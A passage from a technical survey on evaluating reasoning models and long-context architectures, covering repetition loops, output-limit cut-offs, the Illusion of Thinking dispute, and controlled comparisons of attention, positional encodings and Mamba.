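| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

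The two OpenThinker3 models were trained on reasoning generated by a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The gap between 30% and 4% therefore suggests that the smaller student learned some of those probabilities incorrectly.

The measured rate of looping depends on the criterion. When Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if any 10-token string occurred ten times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses flagged only by this looser criterion and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that needed the same algebraic expression many times. The strict criterion, which also looks for identical strings, may miss loops whose wording changes, such as a response in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept deriving the same contradiction in different words.

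Models usually looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. Longer problems are often harder too, so in a length test the share of responses that loop is likely to grow with length. Accuracy with greedy decoding would then fall faster than the model's ability to solve the problems.

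The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". A test that requires a finished answer would mark these responses wrong, even though the model had already solved the problem.

### Why a repeat can be the most probable step

Pipis and colleagues identify two ways in which errors in learning lead to loops. The first arises when the right step is hard to learn and an easy alternative leads backwards. They prove a small proposition about this. Suppose that there are n kinds of situation, all equally common in the training data. In situation i, the data take the right step a_i with probability 1 − p. With probability p they take an easy step a_0, such as restating a known fact, which is the same in every situation. If a model can't tell the situations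 apart, it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them, and the set that fits the data best is

probability of the easy step = p

probability of each hard step = (1 − p) / n

These are the average frequencies over all the situations, since each hard step is the right one in only one situation out of n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step gets 0.30 and each hard step gets 0.14, as in the example above. The right step appears 70% of the time in the training data, but greedy decoding always picks the easy one. This happens whenever n is greater than (1 − p) / p, so with p = 0.3 three indistinguishable steps are enough.

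A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop by making it try other steps, but it doesn't help the model pick the right one of the five. The right step has a probability of 14% at T = 1 and 15% at T = 2, and no temperature can raise it above one sixth, where all six options are equally likely. If every wrong step eventually leads back to the same point, the model needs about seven attempts on average at T = 1, compared with 1.4 for a model that had learned the data perfectly.

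Pipis and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 85 million parameters on a path-finding task. A start node leads to a root with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one branch. Choosing the right branch at the root is hard, while every later step has only one way forward. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The trained model learned the easy jump back to the start but not which branch to choose. With greedy decoding, it moved back and forth between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

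In a second version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches before returning. Accuracy was near zero with greedy decoding but about 72% at T = 1. The walks at T = 1 averaged 67.4 steps, whereas a perfect learner would have needed 24.6. On a graph with shorter branches, where the right choice was easier to learn, loops almost disappeared and accuracy was near perfect at every temperature.

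Something similar seems to happen in real reasoning. On an AIME problem about pairing 12 letters to form words, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time. The teacher produced two distinct continuations, neither of which looped and one of which reached the correct answer. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check whether each contained a key insight. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, the student's count rose to 8, still far below the teacher's 32.

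The second mechanism can cause loops even without a hard step. In another version of the graph task, the training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. The model should therefore give each branch a probability of 0.2. Its probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted along the walk. The branch with the highest probability was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the start. Greedy decoding turned these errors into loops by choosing the same branch repeatedly. Its accuracy was 44%, compared with about 99% at every positive temperature tested.

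Greedy decoding is a poor test of what this model learned. A perfect learner would give all five branches equal probability on every visit. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, greedy decoding could then take the same branch every time and miss the goal on four graphs out of five. The model has to vary its choices, which it can do through sampling or by learning to from its training data. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour branches not yet visited, greedy accuracy rose to 100%.

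Raising the temperature helps more when the learning errors are small. In the random-branch task, the errors were small, and the model's walks at T = 1 were about as long as those in the training data. Where the right branch was hard to learn, the walks stayed almost three times as long as necessary. Real student models resemble the second case because they still write longer responses than their teachers at high temperatures, so they are more likely to run out of tokens even when they don't loop.

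Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen itself. In real responses, the model's confidence in the next repetition grew as the text repeated. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph task by making one in every thousand training walks an endless loop. This change to the training data had no noticeable effect early in a walk, but after several repetitions the probability of another approached 1. The pattern resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, except that the model copies its own repetitions rather than its mistakes.

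### What loops and cut-offs do to a comparison

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on 300 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that looped most in the AIME tests, scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% with sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% with sampling, and 63% of its greedy responses fell into repetition loops.

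In 92% of R1-Distill's greedy failures, the response reached the output limit before finishing. Fan then stopped these responses at various points between segments of the reasoning and forced the model to answer. In 54.8% of them, at least one stopping point gave the correct answer. The model could therefore produce the right answer in about half of all the greedy failures (0.92 × 0.548). This estimate is generous because it counts a problem as solved if any stopping point works, much as a length oracle does.

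A fairer method is to force the model to answer once, when it reaches the output limit. This raised R1-Distill's accuracy at the recommended temperature of 0.6 from 73.3% to 80.2%. That temperature had therefore avoided many of the failures of greedy decoding, but the output limit still caused some.

Cut-offs can also make training look more effective than it is. Fan trained R1-Distill further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to a problem and training favours the correct ones. Under ordinary scoring, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When both the original and trained models had to give an answer on reaching the output limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points. The training had mostly taught the model to finish in time, which is useful to anyone who runs it with the same limit but isn't evidence of better mathematical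 reasoning.

The same problem affected a comparison between GRPO and a training method Fan designed for responses that ran past the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Fan's method reduced the share of greedy responses that reached the limit from 25.4% to 16.9%, and it beat GRPO by 5.2 to 7.0 points. With forced answers at a temperature of 0.6, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Because both the scoring and the temperature had changed, these figures don't show how much each narrowed the gap.

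Fixing repetition loops can account for far larger gains. GRPO raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 training steps, which Fan attributes to repairing these loops. A second method, which updated only about 40 tokens per step, reached 63.6%, mostly by changing the first few tokens so that the model no longer repeated the problem.

### When the answer doesn't fit

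An output limit can cap the length of problem a model can solve, even if the model never loops. The addition format described earlier, which writes out every column, takes six tokens per digit plus one more for the whole sum. With a limit of 200 tokens, a model has room for at most 33 digits, so accuracy drops to zero from 34 digits on, however well the model adds.

The ceiling is harder to calculate for reasoning models because the length of their reasoning varies between attempts. *LEAPS* (2026) tests whether models can track changes over long inputs, such as cups swapping places. It allowed 16,000 tokens for thinking, twice as many as earlier work, so that the limit wouldn't affect the results. Many models, especially from the Qwen family, still ran out of tokens on some tasks before giving an answer. In one example, a Qwen model was still tracking the swaps one by one when it ran out.

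*For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tests coordination between separate copies of a model, limited each attempt to 2,500 tokens. In trial runs without a limit, successful attempts almost always ended well before 2,500 tokens, and attempts that ran longer were consistently stuck in loops. Trial runs are a sensible basis for a limit, but the test counts every attempt that exceeds it as a failure and used no other limits, so the effect on the scores is unknown. In a length test, a limit based on short problems could cut off longer solutions that are sound.

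### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about output limits began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. The dispute centres on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

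Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They sampled at T = 1 with a limit of 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 responses for each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly every puzzle with five disks, but almost none with about eight or more. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below the token limit.

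Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the test's design caused the collapse. The reply, much of which Claude Opus wrote, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. The table uses this estimate. Its last column shows how accuracy would fall if a model solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time and had the same chance of error on every move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Accuracy at constant reliability |
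|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | below 0.001% |

With 13 disks, the list of moves alone exceeds the 64,000-token limit, so no model could have passed. With 12 disks, the list fits but leaves only about 23,000 tokens for reasoning. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the moves take up 4% of it, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit. As the last column shows, a model's score could fall steeply between 8 and 12 disks even if its reliability per move stayed the same. However, a score near zero at eight disks means the model had become less reliable per move.

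In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 in the eight-disk puzzle, and within about the first 100 moves with ten disks. A response that breaks the rules at move 50 has failed before the output limit could affect it. The researchers also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version.

Lawsen's second objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable, was correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and they note that the models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

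Lawsen also argues that models stop early because they treat the full list as too long, and quotes an output that ends with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a reliable estimate. This shows that the models could write down the general method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry out thousands of moves without an error. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the method in the prompt hardly changed the puzzle size at which they failed.

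#### Sampling and greedy decoding on the puzzles

To check whether unlucky sampling caused the collapse in accuracy, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding. Accuracy still collapsed, and on two puzzles it did so at smaller sizes. With eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy was 18.2% with sampling but had already collapsed with greedy decoding. In Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, greedy decoding failed with only four blocks, where sampling scored 44.1%.

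They conclude that sampling errors were not the main cause. The result does rule out the explanation that the model ranked every correct move first and failed only because sampling sometimes picked a lower-ranked one. But a reasoning model can also fail under greedy decoding by getting stuck in a loop, as the AIME tests showed. When greedy decoding fails on a four-block puzzle that the model often solves with sampling, the cause may well be a loop rather than an inability to solve the puzzle. To separate the two, a researcher would need to count the loops among the greedy failures.

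#### What later tests found

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed, although no response reached the limit. They then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to write a long answer in one go, but they failed on even smaller puzzles because they kept returning to earlier positions. The study used single runs and did not compare temperatures, so sampling might have affected how often the models looped.

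*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by splitting the solution into short stages. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. Over ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Output length therefore can't be the whole cause, though a model starting partway through also has to work out which part of the solution comes next. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards and often moved legally back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

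River Crossing gave the opposite result. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty.

The best evidence on early stopping comes from *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models with up to 12 disks, keeping every solution within the models' output limits. They then used a panel of language models to sort the failures into responses that broke off with a claim that the task was too long or exceeded the available tokens, and attempts with wrong moves.

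| Model | Failures that broke off over length | Failures with wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Lawsen was thus largely right about two of the main models in the original study, at least when failures at all sizes are counted together. For the other four models, most failures were wrong solutions. A model that broke off might still have failed had it continued. But Igbinedion and colleagues found that further training on correct solutions without such claims made the claims less than half as frequent and improved accuracy, so some of the failures were avoidable.

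The original test included River Crossing puzzles that were unsolvable and Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose answers were too long for the output limit. The revised version leaves both out. The 64,000-token limit did not cause the collapse at about eight disks. Models differ in how many of their remaining failures come from stopping early, looping or losing track of the disks, and the breakdown isn't known for all of them. All the models tested date from 2025, so the size at which they failed doesn't show the limit of the strongest systems of late 2026.

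### Telling the failures apart

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between a wrong answer, a loop and a cut-off. Evaluators should first record whether each output ended with the end token or at the output limit. The table shows an imaginary test with 100 short and 100 long problems.

| Outcome | Short problems | Long problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct | 90 | 50 |
| Finished, wrong | 8 | 12 |
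| At the limit, with a loop | 1 | 14 |
| At the limit, no loop | 1 | 24 |

Accuracy falls by 40 points, but finished wrong answers increase by only four. Most of the drop comes from responses that never gave an answer. Leaving those responses out would give 81% accuracy on the long problems (50 out of 62), which is probably too high because the unfinished problems are likely harder.

For the 24 responses without a loop, the best check is to run them again with a much higher limit. Accuracy on the long problems would then fall between 50%, if none of them finishes correctly, and 74%, if they all do. Where a higher limit is too expensive, the researcher can force an answer at the existing limit, using the same method for every model and length. A correct forced answer shows that the model had got far enough to give it, but a wrong one may only mean that the reasoning was incomplete.

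Raising the output limit won't usually help a model that is stuck in a loop. The researcher can instead cut the response just before the repetition starts and sample several continuations at the developer's recommended temperature. If many reach the right answer, greedy decoding was the main obstacle. If they leave the loop but rarely make progress, as OpenThinker3-1.5B's did on the letter problem, the model probably hasn't learned the next step well enough. Researchers who search for repeated strings automatically should also read some of the responses, because the search can flag text that isn't a loop and miss loops whose wording changes.

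Responses that end normally also need checking, because the model may have stopped partway through a long list. For tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, a program can find the first wrong move. If there is one, the model made a content error, whatever happened later. If every move is correct but the list is incomplete, the model stopped too early, and the researcher can ask it to continue from the last position to see whether it can finish.

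## Comparing architectures with decoding held fixed

A test can avoid loops, cut-offs and unlucky draws if every answer is only a few tokens long and the evaluators use the same decoding method for every model. Differences in score must then come from the models, including how the researchers trained and adjusted them. Hu and colleagues ran such a comparison in November 2026, training transformers with 345 million parameters on sequences of 8K tokens (K = 1,024) and testing them on sequences of up to 512K.

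### Varying one part at a time

The study consists of two comparisons. The first keeps one type of attention and changes the positional encoding, and the second keeps one encoding and changes the attention. There were four encodings:

- **Rotary**, with its standard rotation speeds.
- **HoPE**, which keeps the fast rotary components and stops the slow ones from rotating.
- **T5**, which adds a learned amount to each attention score depending on the distance between the two tokens.
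- **None**.

Full attention reads every earlier token. The other three types are sparse, meaning they divide the text into blocks, score each block and read only some of them. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these, HiLS, in July. HiLS reads the 32 highest-scoring blocks and the most recent 512 tokens. Its block scores also determine how much weight each block gets, so training improves them directly. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) also reads a fixed number of blocks, while DashAttention can read more as the text grows.

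The three tasks come from RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tests. In the single-needle task, the model has to find one planted item. In the multi-key task, the text contains several planted key-value pairs, and the model has to give the values for two of the keys. In variable tracking, it has to follow a chain of assignments, such as X = 5, Y = X, Z = Y. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 8K, 16K, 32K, 128K and 512K, in that order. Each percentage is based on 100 items.

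| Attention and encoding | Single needle | Multi-key | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 / 99 | 91 / 85 / 89 / 88 / 91 | 73 / 65 / 67 / 69 / 52 |
| HiLS, T5 | 100 / 100 / 99 / 97 / 96 | 95 / 90 / 88 / 64 / 66 | 81 / 73 / 59 / 35 / 27 |
| HiLS, none | 99 / 92 / 44 / 3 / 0 | 91 / 66 / 16 / 0 / 0 | 77 / 43 / 6 / 0 / 0 |
| HiLS, rotary | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
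| Full, HoPE | 100 / 99 / 75 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 92 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 54 / 16 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
| NSA, HoPE | 89 / 61 / 25 / 9 / 0 | 58 / 24 / 10 / 2 / 0 | 33 / 3 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 85 / 71 / 13 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 18 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 13 / 7 / 0 / 0 |

Changing only the encoding drops HiLS from 100% to 0% on the single-needle task at 16K. Changing only the attention has the same effect at 128K. So neither HiLS nor HoPE is enough by itself, and a study that tested only one version of each architecture could have attributed the result to the wrong component.

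Each row gives one set of scores, with no range across seeds. However, the July paper also tested HiLS and full attention with HoPE, apparently in separate training runs, and found the same pattern. On the single needle, HiLS scored 99% at 512K, while full attention had fallen to 72% by 32K. Smaller differences are less reliable, since full attention scored 36% on variable tracking at 8K in July and 54% in November.

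### Reach, and what the scoring leaves out

Hu and colleagues define a model's reach as the longest tested length at which it keeps at least 80% of its own 8K score. Full attention with HoPE averages 84.3% over the three tasks at 8K, so its threshold is 67.5%. The model averages 69.0% at 16K and 28.0% at 32K, so its reach is 16K. HiLS with HoPE has a reach of 512K, the longest length tested. HiLS with T5 has a reach of 32K among the lengths in the table.

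Reach is relative to a model's own 8K score, so it has the same weakness as the ratios discussed earlier. NSA would need only 26% on variable tracking to pass. A few test items can also double a model's reach. On the single needle, full attention scored 75% at 32K, 5 points below the 80% threshold, and the standard error with 100 items is 4.3 points.

An answer counts as correct if the model predicts every token except the end token, given the correct preceding tokens. For the content of the answer, this is equivalent to greedy exact match, so neither sampling nor repetition loops can affect the scores. But the test doesn't show whether the models would stop in the right place. The answers also stay short, so the test covers long inputs but not long outputs.

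The models had also been trained on these tasks. The researchers converted 5% of the training samples into RULER-style problems, because models this small follow instructions poorly. The scores therefore show whether a skill learned at 8K still works in longer texts, but not whether ordinary training would produce that skill or how the models would handle real documents.

### Unfamiliar positions

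The first of the study's three explanations is the unfamiliar angles that rotary encoding produces beyond the training window. With 64 numbers per attention head and the standard rotary settings, component i completes a full turn every

2π × 10,000^(i/32) tokens, for i = 0 to 31

The fastest component completes a full turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 47,000. Over 8K tokens the slowest turns only 63 degrees, and over 16K it turns 125 degrees. HoPE stops every component that takes more than 4,096 tokens per turn, which leaves 23 of the 32 rotating.

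YaRN is a method that rescales rotary positions after training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test length by the training window to get s, which is 2 at 16K.
2. Count the turns each component completes within the training window.
3. Leave the speed unchanged for components with more than 32 turns. They mainly encode short distances, and training covered all their angles.
4. Divide the speed by s for components with less than one turn. The slowest then turns by 63 degrees over 16K tokens, the same as over 8K in training.
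5. Use a blend of the two speeds for the components in between.
6. Multiply the vectors that attention compares by 1 + 0.1 ln(s), which is 1.07 at 16K. This sharpens attention.

YaRN, the adjustment mentioned earlier, raised full attention with rotary encoding from 0% to 99% on the single needle at 16K. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar angles contributed to the failure, but YaRN also sharpens attention, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the angles. On variable tracking, the score at 16K rose only to 21%, half its value at 8K, so positions can't be the whole explanation.

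A model with no positional encoding can't be exposed to unfamiliar angles, but it can still learn to depend on position. Hu and colleagues trained small networks to predict a token's position from the hidden states of HiLS. After 30,000 training steps, their average error was 47% lower than from always guessing the same position. For HiLS with HoPE, it was 15% lower.

Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the average score of the model without an encoding rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. It would therefore have seemed to extrapolate far better if tested at 10,000 steps than at 30,000. Even when all models are compared after the same number of steps, their ranking may depend on the number chosen.

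### Diluted attention and attention temperature

The second explanation is that attention spreads out as the number of tokens grows. If a token has an attention score of s_j, it receives the weight

a_j = exp(α s_j) / Σ_k exp(α s_k)

where α is normally 1. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points higher than every other token, and all the others are tied. It gets 27% of the attention among 8K tokens but only 4% among 64K, although its lead hasn't changed.

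The attention temperature is 1/α, so a larger α means a lower temperature and sharper attention. The formula resembles the one for sampling temperature, but attention temperature acts inside the model, where it changes the hidden states and thus the token scores. It can therefore turn a wrong greedy answer into a correct one, whereas sampling temperature never changes which token is ranked first. Reporting only "temperature 0" leaves the attention temperature unspecified.

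Hu and colleagues measured dilution by the entropy of the attention weights. In full attention with HoPE, entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to an even spread over about 1,200. The average change between these lengths was 2.6 nats for full attention and 1.4 for DashAttention, compared with 0.3 for NSA and 0.2 for HiLS, which both read a fixed number of blocks.

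They then sharpened full attention with logarithmic query scaling. For a token at position p beyond 8,192, it sets

α = 1 + 0.1 × ln(p / 8,192)

At 64K, α is 1.21. In the example above, the relevant token's lead grows from 8 to 9.7 and its weight rises from 4% to 19%, still short of the original 27%. The coefficient that would keep the weight constant is one divided by the lead, so 0.1 is exactly right for a lead of 10. Because leads vary, no single coefficient can keep every token's weight constant.

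The scaling cut the change in entropy by about half and raised the multi-key score at 32K from 4% to 97%. The model's weights stayed the same, so dilution must have caused most of that failure.

### Poor ranking of evidence

NSA's entropy is almost as stable as HiLS's, but NSA fails at much shorter lengths. Hu and colleagues therefore measured how often each model ranked a block containing the needed evidence first in at least one layer. On the single-needle test at 64K, HiLS with HoPE did so 98% of the time, NSA 10% and DashAttention 1%.

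This explanation has weaker support than the other two because the study has no experiment that corrects only the ranking. The ranking also doesn't always match the accuracy. NSA ranked the evidence first only 29% of the time at 8K but answered 89% of the single-needle questions correctly. For HiLS with T5 on variable tracking, the evidence ranked first more often as the text grew, from 35% at 8K to 48% at 32K, while accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. Finding the right block seems necessary at long lengths, but the model also has to combine what it finds.

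### Adjustments for every architecture

YaRN and logarithmic scaling can completely change how architectures compare. The table gives scores on the same three tasks at 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K, in that order.

| Model | Adjustment | Single needle | Multi-key | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, rotary | none | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Full, rotary | YaRN | 99 / 92 / 74 / 44 | 93 / 84 / 58 / 39 | 21 / 6 / 3 / 1 |
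| HiLS, rotary | none | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| HiLS, rotary | YaRN | 100 / 96 / 81 / 71 | 65 / 60 / 42 / 27 | 20 / 10 / 12 / 2 |
| Full, HoPE | none | 99 / 75 / 1 / 0 | 92 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 17 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Full, HoPE | logarithmic scaling | 100 / 100 / 100 / 98 | 98 / 97 / 83 / 48 | 19 / 18 / 21 / 6 |

If researchers had applied YaRN to only one of the two rotary models, that model would have led by about 100 points on the single-needle task at 16K. With YaRN on both, they are one point apart at 16K, and at 128K HiLS does better on the single-needle task while full attention does better on the multi-key task.

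Logarithmic scaling raises the reach of full attention with HoPE from 16K to 64K, though its average of 68.0% barely passes the 67.5% threshold. At 128K, the scaling also cuts HiLS's lead on the single-needle task from 100 points to 2, but HiLS still leads on variable tracking by 69% to 6%, so its advantage there is much better established. Hu and colleagues tried this scaling only on full attention. It might also help DashAttention, whose attention spreads out too.

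The July paper shows how uneven treatment can enlarge the gap between architectures. Hu, Wei and colleagues gave HiLS and full attention the HoPE encoding but tested NSA and DashAttention only with rotary encoding. On the single-needle test at 16K, NSA scored 6% and DashAttention 0%. In the November study, with HoPE, they scored 61% and 71%. HiLS still came first, but its lead fell from 94 points to 29. The separate training runs may explain part of the change.

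Using the same settings for every model isn't always fair either. The July paper also continued training at 256K tokens with two values of the rotary base, the 10,000 in the formula above. Raising the base to 10 million increased the single-needle score of full attention with rotary encoding from 1% to 99% at 256K. For HiLS with HoPE, the same change cut the multi-key score from 79% to 5%. It is better to choose settings separately for each architecture, using lengths set aside for that purpose, and to report the unadjusted scores as well.

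State-space models have their own adjustments for longer sequences. In Mamba, old information fades by a factor of exp(−AΔ) at each token, where A is a learned constant and Δ is a step size that depends on the input. If this factor is 0.999, about 14% of the information remains after 2,000 tokens but practically none after 16,000. Dividing A by 8 would leave 14% after 16,000. Earlier methods rescaled Δ, which also controls how strongly each new token enters the state. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rescaling A works better.

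Published comparisons don't always include adjustments such as position rescaling. In *Recall with Reasoning* (2025), Ma, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba, the transformer Phi-2 and the hybrid model Hymba on the same data, with examples of up to 6,000 tokens. On conversations of about 100,000 tokens, Mamba scored around 10% and the other two scored almost zero. They conclude that Mamba extrapolates better, but the main text mentions no position rescaling for Phi-2, so unfamiliar positions may account for some of its failure.

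### Attention and Mamba in a diffusion model

*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares attention with Mamba in diffusion language models. Its three models have about 3 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. One uses attention in all 28 layers, one uses Mamba in all 28, and the third is a hybrid with 5 attention layers and 23 Mamba layers. The models generate one block of 32 tokens at a time. Data, training objective and decoding were the same for all three, but the Mamba model had 13% more parameters than the attention model, and the hybrid had 11% more.

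The first table gives percentage accuracy at finding a planted passkey. The second gives the average score on LongBench, a set of 16 realistic tasks, using greedy decoding and stored results for earlier blocks.

| Passkey | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 100 | 53.4 | 37.9 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| Mamba | 99.0 | 75.7 | 32.3 | 23.6 | 22.3 |

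| LongBench | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Hybrid | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Mamba | 11.2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.2 |

The attention model clearly did worst at long lengths on both tests. The paper describes the Mamba and hybrid models as extrapolating to 8 to 16 times their training length, but that description depends on a generous standard. By Hu and colleagues' definition of reach, none of the three models gets past 1K. Even Mamba scores 75.7% at 2K, below its threshold of 79.2%.

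Mamba's remaining accuracy also comes mostly from recent text. At 16K, it found 99% of the passkeys placed next to the question. Since the test used five depths equally often, its accuracy at the other four must have averaged about 3%. A model that could use only the last few hundred tokens would have scored nearly as well. The LongBench test cuts text from the middle of each document to fit the chosen length, so a flat score means that the additional text neither helped nor harmed Mamba.

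The study also tested the attention and hybrid models with NTK-RoPE, a position adjustment that slows the rotary components. The attention model's passkey scores didn't change at any length. However, at 2K and 4K, both models' scores on both tests are identical to the last digit with and without the adjustment. This suggests that the adjustment didn't change the computation at those lengths, perhaps because it only took effect beyond 4K. If so, the collapse at 2K only shows how attention performs without the adjustment. Hu and colleagues found that YaRN almost entirely reversed a failure at twice the training length, so it would be worth trying here.

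### Tasks that reverse the ranking

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a third controlled comparison, which found that whether transformers or recurrent models do better depends on the task. It trained a transformer, the recurrent network Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid of the two on short programs. It scored only the final answer token, so differences in when the models stop or how they recover from mistakes couldn't affect the result.

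- **State tracking:** the program repeatedly reassigns five variables, and the model gives the final value of one. The recurrent network and the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the number of updates grew, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly.
- **Recall:** the program lists up to 128 bits, and the model gives the bit at a certain position. The transformer and the hybrid stayed at or near 100%, while the recurrent network fell to 83% with 64 bits and 68% with 128.
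- **Both together:** the program changes the variables and then uses one of them to look up a bit. Only the hybrid remained almost perfect.

The recurrent network's accuracy at state tracking depended on whether a multiplier in its updates, λ, could be negative. Suppose its state holds two values, x and y, and an update keeps their sum but multiplies their difference by λ. With λ = −1, the values swap. With λ = 0, both become their average, and the network can no longer tell which was which. Without negative values of λ, accuracy with 64 updates fell to 21%, about chance for five possible answers. Anyone who compared architectures using only this version would have concluded that the recurrent network can't track state.

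A fixed-size state also limits how much a model can copy. Once the model has read the input, its output can depend on the input only through that state. If the state holds b bits, the model can produce at most 2^b different outputs under greedy decoding, so it can copy at most 2^b of the 2^n strings of n bits. With b = 1,000 and n = 1,010, that is fewer than one string in a thousand. *To Infinity and Beyond* proves a general version of this limit. It still holds if the model writes out its reasoning, but not if the model can store and retrieve information with an external tool.

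Transformers can fail to copy an input even though they can look back at all of it. To continue a copy of 7 2 9 4 after writing "7 2", a model can search for the earlier "7 2" and take the next digit. That search can't find the right place in a long string of identical letters, because every position looks the same. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that transformers with standard encodings failed on long repeated strings even within the training range. They then built a transformer that records each token's distance from the start as its remainders after division by several small primes. It copied almost perfectly up to about 5,005 tokens. The combinations of remainders start to repeat at that point, because 5,005 is the product of the primes.

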